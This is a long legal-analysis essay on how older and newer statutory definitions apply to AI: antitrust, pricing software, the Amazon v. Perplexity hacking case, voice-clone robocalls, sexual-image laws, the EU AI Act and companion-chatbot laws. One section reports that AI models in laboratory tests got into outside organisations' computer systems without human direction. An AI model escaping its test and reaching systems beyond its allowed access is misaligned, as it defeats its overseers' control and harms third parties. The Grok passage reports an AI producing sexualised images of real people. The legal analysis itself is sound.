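The government did better against Google, whose search engine is also free. Two federal judges have held that Google illegally monopolised markets in search and advertising, and Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* contrasts those rulings with Meta's win. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that general search engines form a market, without requiring a SSNIP test. He considered practical signs, such as how the industry and the public treat search engines, and gave weight to a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The study resembled the quality test that scholars had proposed.

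*United States v. Google* suggests that a zero price need not defeat an antitrust case when the evidence is good. Regulators may not find such good evidence against AI companies, which now know that an internal study of this kind can help prove a monopoly.

By September 2025, when Mehta decided what Google had to do about its monopoly, chatbots had become an important part of the case. No witness at the first trial had described them as a near-term threat to search engines. Mehta now thought some AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. This was one reason for his caution, and he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

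The judge also worried that Google might use the same methods to dominate AI. He therefore banned exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app as well as its search engine, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay phone makers and browser companies to feature its products. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

### Subscribers and publishers

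ChatGPT subscribers pay a price that a court can measure, but that has not been enough to win an antitrust case. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), subscribers alleged that a secret agreement let Microsoft control the supply of computing power to OpenAI, its competitor. They said this restriction had inflated ChatGPT's prices from the start. They claimed that during a price war in February 2025, its prices reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors for the same amount of text.

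Microsoft replied that any injury to subscribers was "indirect and speculative" (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). That objection does not depend on how the market is defined. The subscribers had bought from OpenAI but were suing its supplier, so they had to show that a computing contract affected the price of a monthly plan. In September 2026 the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

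Tests based on what customers would do can also miss harm to suppliers. A person who asks Google how long to boil an egg may like getting the answer from an AI Overview, so Google's service has improved under a test based on users' experience. But the website that supplied the answer loses a visitor and some advertising income.

Chegg, which sells study help, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025. They said that Google gave publishers a choice between letting it use their work in AI answers without payment and risking a less visible place in its search results. Judge Mehta, who had already found that Google was a monopolist, dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), he reasoned in part that publishers' expectation of getting readers from Google in return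 for their content was not an agreement that antitrust law protects.

Mehta accepted that publishers were under financial pressure but said antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology. Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, interprets the ruling as showing a gap between concerns about monopoly power and what federal law covers. Google has meanwhile started paying about 100 publishers in a pilot scheme. It can decide which publishers receive offers and how much to offer them, an arrangement that a publisher with a legal right to payment would not have to accept.

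### Legislatures that changed or avoided the market test

A 2017 amendment to the German competition act says that a service consumers use for free can form a market, which a court in Düsseldorf had questioned in 2015. A company therefore cannot end a case by pointing out that its service is free. The amendment also tells the authorities what to consider when assessing the power of online platforms and networks, including access to data, how hard it is to switch and whether people use several services at once. Germany's competition authority relied on these factors in 2019 when it found that Facebook dominated the German market for social networks. But the amendment provides no unit for measuring quality or data, so a German economist would find it about as hard as an American one to decide whether a chatbot had become 5% worse.

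The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 goes further and lets regulators skip the market test. It imposes a new duty, or rather a long list of them, on "gatekeepers", which are large companies that provide certain listed services. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products in search rankings, for example, or combine people's data from different services without their consent. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these thresholds:

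- It had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
- It provides the same listed service in at least three EU countries.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

A regulator can count users whether or not they pay. A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper.

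Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the difficulty is instead whether an AI service fits the list of covered services. The list has ten categories, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. As of late 2026, generative AI is not a separate category, and adding it would require new EU legislation. A chatbot could still qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant. The DMA defines a search engine in nearly the same way as the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026. But ChatGPT's search feature launched only in October 2024, so it cannot yet have been above the DMA's user threshold for three full years. To designate it sooner under the DMA, the Commission would have to investigate and make a case for doing so.

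The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies more easily to AI features inside a service that the European Commission has already designated under it. Google Search is one such service, and the DMA requires Google to share some search data with competing search engines. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what data Google must share and whether chatbot companies can have it. By October, according to PYMNTS, Google had gone to court over the EU's data-sharing orders.

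The UK combines the two methods. Its Competition and Markets Authority can set special rules for a company after investigating and finding that it has lasting power in a digital activity. The authority made this finding about Google's search services in October 2025, including AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. Three months later it proposed that publishers be able to keep their work out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search results. This would give British publishers much of what Penske failed to get from a US court.

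### The case for leaving the tests alone

Some scholars think new rules for AI would be premature. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, opposes pre-emptive antitrust action in generative AI because the industry is young and many companies compete at each stage of production. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, argues that ChatGPT's success suggests data does not give incumbents an unbeatable advantage. Google and Meta had far more data about users than OpenAI did in 2022, yet OpenAI made chatbots popular.

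Recent cases offer this view some support. The market in *FTC v. Meta* changed faster than the lawsuit progressed, and even the subscribers suing Microsoft describe a price war among AI companies. Mehta's decision on Google search shows that a court can find a monopoly in a free service using existing tests. And many products AI companies need, including chips and cloud computing, have prices, so the SSNIP test works on them as usual.

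However, OpenAI's success shows only that a newcomer could enter in 2022. Training a leading model has since become much more expensive, and a newcomer now also has to compete with products that hundreds of millions of people use every day. Google's search engine also had many rivals in its early years. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the company was still appealing over the remedies six years later. Existing tests may be flexible enough to identify a monopoly eventually, but a small competitor may go out of business before then.

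The DMA's thresholds have the opposite weakness. They are quick to apply, but the rules for gatekeepers may then burden a large company that cannot exclude rivals and already faces strong competition. Which mistake is worse depends partly on how easily a market can recover. Waiting to intervene is riskier when a chatbot holds years of conversations that a person cannot take elsewhere than when customers can switch chatbots in an afternoon.

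### Shared pricing software and the word "agreement"

Antitrust law also covers companies that work together, even if none of them is a monopolist. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade, which courts treat as requiring an agreement. Two landlords have an agreement if they meet and fix their rents, but not if each merely copies the other's advertised rents, even if tenants end up paying just as much.

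Competitors can use pricing software to coordinate prices without meeting. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, such as the rents that tenants were actually paying. Tenants sued within days, arguing that landlords had in effect agreed to fix rents by giving RealPage their data and following its recommendations, knowing that their competitors were doing the same.

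In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let the main claims proceed. The Justice Department and eight states filed their own case against RealPage in August 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and to train its models on competitors' confidential data only if it was at least a year old. By then, more than two dozen landlords and other companies had agreed to pay tenants over $141 million.

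The settlements did not resolve what counts as an "agreement", and other courts have read the term narrowly. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential information with another, and the judges held that buying the same product from the same supplier was not an unlawful restraint of trade.

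Two states passed laws that October. New York's applies only to rented homes and forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses information from two or more landlords. A tenant doesn't need to show that the landlords had any understanding with each other. RealPage sued in November, arguing that a recommended rent is a form of advice and that the law therefore violates its right to free speech.

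California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. Using one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, although conspiracies to fix prices were already illegal. The law adds a ban on coercing anyone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to bring in California courts, because claimants no longer have to describe facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This change could matter more than the new definition, because the companies that sell and use pricing software usually hold the strongest evidence of how it works.

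Both laws assume that competitors share software. In a 2020 simulation, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave each seller its own learning algorithm and found that the algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. Neither state's law clearly covers that. But California's definition could include an ordinary chatbot. If two bakeries in Fresno each ask ChatGPT what to charge for a loaf, and it checks other local bakeries' prices before answering, both have used a common pricing algorithm. They break the law only if they agreed to use it or somebody coerced them into accepting the answer.

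## Hacking, robocall and sexual-image laws

The Supreme Court reversed William McBoyle's conviction in 1931 because an ordinary reader would not have called an aeroplane a "vehicle". Judges are still wary of stretching laws that punish people. When AI software visits a website or publishes a picture, it can also be hard to say which person did it, whereas McBoyle had plainly arranged the flight.

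### An AI agent goes shopping

The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from the 1980s. At first it protected only government computers and those that held financial or national security data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which now includes almost any machine connected to the internet. The Act punishes "whoever ... intentionally accesses" such a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

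In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to buy something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. Perplexity launched it anyway, and did not use the line of text, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

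Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, who had called the question close, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. Three Ninth Circuit judges set that order aside on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Judge Milan Smith held that the word "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

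The definition of "whoever" that Smith cited comes from the part of the criminal code about firearms. This may be a mistake, but it hardly matters, because the general definition in federal law also covers people and organisations. Both definitions include companies, so ruling out the Assistant left Perplexity as a possible defendant, and Smith still had to decide whether the company had used its tool to "access" Amazon.

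The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith looked at which machines had exchanged data. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and displayed the page. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon and received only what the user's computer sent them. Smith concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

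Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while the Assistant navigates the store on its own, on instructions from Perplexity. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, quoted by Stockopedia, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in. Tung later joined Smith's opinion.

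Earlier cases offered little guidance. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court focused on whether Power had permission and assumed that it had accessed Facebook's computers. In 2022 a trial judge refused to apply the Act to a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Assistant does more than copy data.

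Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, since the same words define both the crime and the civil claim. If Perplexity was hacking, its customers might be guilty of conspiring with or helping it. He doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to prosecution for using a browser to shop.

I find the reading of "access" persuasive, but it makes the result depend on where the browser runs. Suppose Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre and showed the customer a live picture of it. The customer would type the same request and receive the same parcel, and Amazon would have the same objections, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's directly. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that a design like this could lead to a different result.

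Smith left open whether Perplexity might one day control the Assistant so closely that the company itself would be gaining entry. Commenting on McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman calls that point an "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal bills while courts look for it.

The opinion is less convincing about California's own hacking law, which also punishes anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer "to be accessed" without permission. Perplexity's servers directed where the Assistant went, which seems a lot like causing access. Smith answered that the question is still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user, but he did not explain why there could be only one such person.

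On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. In September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop the Assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* reports. The lawsuit continues. The August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws and had offered weak evidence that it would be harmed while the case proceeds.

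Smith did not rule on whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and he noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but it later accepted a $500,000 judgment after a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A shopper who breaks Amazon's terms by sending an agent there might lose an account or face a contract claim.

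### When nobody chose the break-in

Perplexity's customers meant to visit Amazon, but in 2026, AI models that laboratories were testing got into outside organisations' systems without any human having decided that they should. Some people asked why prosecutors had not charged the laboratories. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the laboratories probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because the access has to be intentional.

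The original law applied to people who "knowingly" accessed a computer. In 1986 Congress changed this to "intentionally" so that nobody would commit a crime by accidentally opening the wrong file. The change also makes it difficult to prosecute someone whose software did something they had not asked for or expected.

In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intend the access, and he had written the program to get into other people's computers. An engineer who tells a model to do well on a security test, and believes that the test is sealed off from the internet, has not chosen to get into anyone else's computer.

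Prosecuting the company instead of the engineer doesn't solve the problem, because a US court normally decides what a company intended by looking at what its employees intended. If no employee wanted the break-in, there is no intention to attribute to the company. Treating the agent as a tool makes the company's intent harder to prove, because a tool has no intentions that a court could attribute to its owner. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the Amazon hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, and remarked that the statute was "not really built" for AI. The law firm Shumaker expects similar trouble with any statute that depends on what a person "knows", "obtains" or "causes".

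People who use agents can still break the law. Suppose Priya, a sales manager, tells an agent to get into a competitor's customer database. She intends the access even if the agent chooses the method. If she asks only for the competitor's prices, expecting a web search, and the agent guesses a password, she probably does not intend the access. But if she learns what happened and gives the same agent the same request the next day, a jury could infer that she wanted it to break in again. A laboratory that repeated a test after an escape, without fixing the fault, would similarly have a weaker defense than it had the first time.

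Even serious carelessness is not intent. The competitor could sue Priya's employer for negligence, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a break-in is often a purely financial loss.

### Proposals to remove the need for intent

In September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would avoid the issue of intent. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could also block unsafe models, and the draft would override state AI laws. Injured people could have lost some of their existing rights, depending on which state laws the bill displaced.

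Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, so that companies would work harder to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Civil liability is easier to defend because a company that profits from an agent can buy insurance and pay for the damage, as the owner of a delivery fleet does. Criminal liability is harder to justify for a user who had no reason to expect a break-in, and Congress would have to decide what a user must have known to be convicted.

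In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the gap left by "intentionally". Its sponsors in the House are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs' office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent entered a company's system, the company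 would then not need to show that anyone at the developer intended it.

A claimant might still have to argue about which actions were "unintended" and who counts as the developer when one company trains a model and another turns it into an agent. Timing is another weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would begin 18 months later. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Any new crime Congress creates could not apply to the incidents of 2026, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

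### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for the November election. Officials quickly identified the man responsible as Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with AI software.

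The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress was thinking of machines that dialled one number after another and played an advert. A caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent, and the recipient of an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, began asking about AI calls in November 2023. On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, it announced a unanimous ruling that an AI-generated voice is "artificial". The ruling took effect immediately because it interpreted existing words. The FCC also refused to exempt systems that can converse like a human agent.

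A company can still use a synthetic voice in robocalls if it has the required consent, although many people took the ruling to be a ban. FCC rules let political campaigns make up to three artificial or prerecorded calls to a home landline in thirty days without asking first, but the message must identify the caller and offer a way to opt out.

Kramer's message was a recording, so it was already "prerecorded" under the 1991 Act, as it would have been if a human impressionist had read the script. The ruling matters more for software that composes its side of a conversation during the call, because no recording exists.

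The penalties did not depend on the new interpretation either, because they enforced older rules on caller ID. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for *spoofing*, which means sending false caller ID information to deceive people. The calls had displayed the phone number of a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million over its failure to follow rules on verifying caller ID.

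New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. A jury acquitted him of every charge on 13 June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll, since the national Democratic Party had not approved it. They also argued that Biden was not a candidate, because he had not put his name on the ballot, and that the message never claimed to come from him. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded the jurors. But the dispute over "candidate" did not depend on AI, because it would have been the same if an actor had imitated Biden.

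### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

A week after the acquittal, the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's power to settle what the 1991 Act means. Under the federal Hobbs Act, a company can challenge certain FCC orders only in an appeals court and only within sixty days. Many judges had concluded that trial courts had to follow any such order that an appeals court had not overturned, even in a lawsuit between people who had played no part in the FCC's decision. That rule would have limited the effect of *Loper Bright*, because a judge cannot choose the best reading of a statute while bound by an agency's reading.

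*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* was also about an old definition. The 1991 Act restricts unsolicited adverts sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". McLaughlin sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unwanted faxes. During the case, the FCC decided that an online service that turns faxes into emails is not such a machine. The trial judge felt bound by that decision and rejected the claims of people who had received their faxes online.

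On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the judge should have interpreted the Act independently, with appropriate respect for the FCC's view. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a defendant in a later lawsuit should normally be able to argue that an agency has misread the law. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had created the sixty-day procedure to settle such questions once for everyone.

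A company sued for ignoring the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices can therefore still dispute the ruling in court. No court appears to have rejected it so far, but judges have disagreed with the FCC about other parts of the Act. In 2025, federal judges in Illinois and Florida held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the section that lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules, while a judge in Oregon held that it is. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided that spoken consent can be enough for prerecorded sales calls, although the FCC requires written consent.

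Courts will probably accept the reading of "artificial". A voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, as it was in 1991, when such voices were much less convincing. A defendant's best argument would rest on the Act's home-telephone provision, which restricts using such a voice "to deliver a message". A company could argue that an AI agent that listens and answers questions is having a conversation, not delivering a message. The mobile-phone provision does not contain those words, so this argument would not help with most calls today.

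*McLaughlin* can also hurt callers. McKesson lost the protection of a favourable FCC interpretation when the Supreme Court ruled, and a company that designs its AI calling system around such an interpretation now runs the same risk.

### Laws that required a real child

The Constitution has limited how far Congress can widen definitions in sexual-image laws. The Supreme Court decided in 1982 that governments could ban sexual images of children even when they were not legally obscene, because making them involves abusing a child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only "appear to be" of a minor. The Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because a computer-generated picture might be made without harming any child.

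Congress tried again in 2003, changing the definition to cover computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. In many cases, though, defendants can escape conviction by proving that no actual child was involved. Congress also created a separate offence for obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and specified that the child need not exist. Obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material that is patently offensive and lacks serious value, and the First Amendment does not protect its distribution.

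The 2003 offence could be applied to AI-generated images because Congress had written it to cover images of children who did not exist. In May 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin used it to charge Steven Anderegg, alleging that he had used Stable Diffusion to produce thousands of obscene images of children and had sent some to a 15-year-old boy.

Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in *United States v. Anderegg* in February 2025. The Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The Court later refused to extend that protection to images of real children, but Peterson thought this exception did not apply when the images depicted no real child. He kept the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed the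 dismissal.

If Peterson is right, rewording the statute would not help prosecutors pursue private possession, because the obstacle is the First Amendment. The decision also means that, as generated images become more realistic, investigators may have to establish whether a picture shows a real child before they know which law applies. Time spent on images of invented children leaves them less time to find real ones.

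Many state laws had a simpler gap, because they required proof of a real child and had no equivalent of the 2003 offence. The district attorney's office in Ventura County, California, said it had been unable to prosecute eight cases involving AI-generated material between December 2023 and September 2024. California then amended its definitions to include AI-generated and AI-altered images, effective January 2025. Most other states have passed similar laws.

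In 1994 the British Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" to its law on indecent images of children, defined as images that appear to be photographs, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". The drafters were worried about people editing pictures on home computers, but the definition also covers the output of an AI image generator.

### Forged images of adults

When the victim was an adult, the difficulty was usually the word "image" or a phrase about the victim's body. States had passed laws against sharing intimate pictures without consent, mostly with former partners in mind. Some applied only to pictures of the victim's own intimate parts. A forged nude joins a real woman's face to someone else's body or an invented one, so a defendant could argue that it did not show her.

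States repaired this gap by adding a few words to their sexual-image laws. In 2019 Virginia extended its law to cover a "falsely created" image, and in 2023 New York added images "created or altered by digitization". These changes were simple to draft, but they left victims with different rights depending on where they lived.

The Take It Down Act, a federal law that President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. It treats authentic pictures and "digital forgeries" separately. A digital forgery is an intimate image that was made with AI or other technology and that a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. The maximum sentence for publishing one is two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor.

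The definition leaves out quite a lot. Suppose a man uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague, Hannah, and keeps it on his phone. The Act does not apply, because he has not published it. If he posts it to a group of workmates online, prosecutors must also show that he meant to harm her or that the post did harm her, which should not be difficult. If he turns her into an obvious cartoon, the federal offence does not cover it, because nobody would mistake it for an authentic picture, though she may find it just as humiliating. He could argue that a realistic image stamped "made with AI" would not be mistaken for an authentic picture either, and a court would then have to decide whether the label is part of the image "as a whole".

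The Act also gave platforms a new duty and a year to prepare for it. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply, but Hannah can't sue under the Act herself. Digital rights groups have warned that people will use the system to remove lawful pictures they dislike, because 48 hours leaves little time to check a request and the Act has no specific penalty for false ones.

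In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty to charges that included publishing digital forgeries. The Justice Department described the plea as the first conviction under the Act.

A much larger case arose while the platforms were preparing. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs posted by others. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

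The removal duty would not take effect for more than four months. The criminal offence was already in force, but many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or a sexual act. Prosecutors would also have had to decide who "published" the pictures that did qualify, since a user typed the request and Grok's own account posted the result. Grok, like the Assistant on Amazon, is software and not a person who can commit the offence. The user arguably published the image by asking for it in a public thread. It would be harder to show that xAI, the company behind Grok, knowingly published a particular picture that no employee had seen.

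Regulators therefore turned to other laws. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI two days later and then ordered the company to stop creating and distributing the images. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. A woman whose photographs Grok had altered sued xAI in New York, alleging among other things that Grok was defectively designed. X restricted the editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothes within about three weeks of the first wave of requests, before any court had ruled.

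In February 2026, the British government also hurried into force part of a law that Parliament had already passed. That part makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Under it, the man who made a fake nude of Hannah and kept it on his phone could be guilty in England even if he never showed it to anyone.

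## New definitions written for AI, and what they left out

Congress wrote the Take It Down Act with AI forgeries in mind, but its definition of an intimate image did not cover many of the pictures that Grok produced seven months later. The European Union's AI Act had a bigger gap, which appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the text.

### The AI Act's missing category

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions and advertising. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses. An annex grouped the high-risk uses, including marking exams and sorting job applications, into eight areas. The draft set no new duties for most other software, though chatbot providers had to make sure people knew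 they were dealing with a machine.

This method suits a program with one use. A language model can mark exams, sort applications and write poems, but it had no high-risk purpose if its developer advertised it only as a text generator. A recruiter who used it to rank candidates would probably have taken on the high-risk duties instead, including documenting training data that only the developer had seen.

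Ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt all of these tasks. The omission is therefore closer to Congress leaving out aircraft in 1919, when planes already existed, than to missing a development that nobody could have foreseen.

The text then changed several times.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No rules |
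| Draft by the Council, which represents national governments, November 2021 | Mentioned, mainly to exempt it until somebody gave it a specific purpose |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk duties, with the Commission to settle the details later |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
| Final Act, published July 2024 | Separate duties for general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

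ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, six days before the governments agreed on their position. A year later, France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for the models behind such products. Negotiators reached a deal only in December 2023.

The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, no matter how the developer sells it. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

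These duties began on 2 August 2025, more than four years after the proposal and 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The missing category caused only part of this delay, since negotiators also argued for months about police use of facial recognition.

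If the EU AI Act had passed in early 2022, the EU would have had to start again with a new proposal. Composers had similarly lucky timing in 1908, when they lost in court while Congress was already rewriting copyright law. The final AI Act still has no separate category for AI agents, so regulators have to fit them into the rules for models and systems.

### Five definitions of a companion chatbot

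American states have written narrower laws about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states with chatbot laws by June 2026, and Hawaii's governor signed a twelfth in July. Most of the rules are modest, requiring companies to tell users they are talking to AI, direct people who mention suicide to a crisis line, and take extra care with children. Unlike the bills that would class chatbots as products, these laws create new duties, but each legislature first had to decide which chatbots to cover.

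New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by doing three things:

- It remembers earlier conversations and the user's preferences in order to personalise later ones.
- It asks unprompted questions about emotions.
- It keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

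California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of its designers' intent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers AI that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". That test includes having human traits and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Washington's 2026 law has similar wording but leaves out social needs.

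Colorado's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) and Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) define the category as AI that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", without requiring a relationship. Eichen and Leong put these two states, with Idaho and Iowa, in the group with the broadest laws.

Three kinds of chatbot show how much the wording matters.

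All five laws should cover a romance app whose characters remember the user, ask how he is feeling and tell him they missed him. But New York's law and Oregon's 2026 law each require all three of the behaviours they list, so an app whose characters never raised an emotional subject first might escape both, even if its users were just as attached. Nebraska's law excludes a chatbot that is a feature of some other kind of app, so a social network could argue that the law doesn't cover the romantic characters on its platform.

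Nadia uses a general AI assistant for spreadsheets at work and tells it about her divorce at night. California's definition probably covers the assistant, because it can sustain a relationship and the state's exclusion for productivity tools applies only to a bot "used only" for such purposes. It is doubtful that New York's definition does. The company could argue that it designed the assistant to answer questions, not to simulate a relationship, and New York excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical help. That argument is weaker if the assistant remembers the divorce and asks Nadia the next morning how she is coping. To avoid coverage in Colorado and Nebraska, the company would have to argue that an assistant people operate by talking to it does not "primarily" simulate conversation.

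The definitions in California, New York and Nebraska exclude bots that a business uses only for customer service, such as an airline's bot that rebooks passengers. A committee added Nebraska's exclusion to the bill, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement*. Washington excludes a customer-service bot unless it sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir emotion. The version of Colorado's bill that passed the House had a looser exclusion, which covered any program "primarily designed" for shopping or customer support.

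| Law | Duties apply from | Romance app | General assistant as confidant | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
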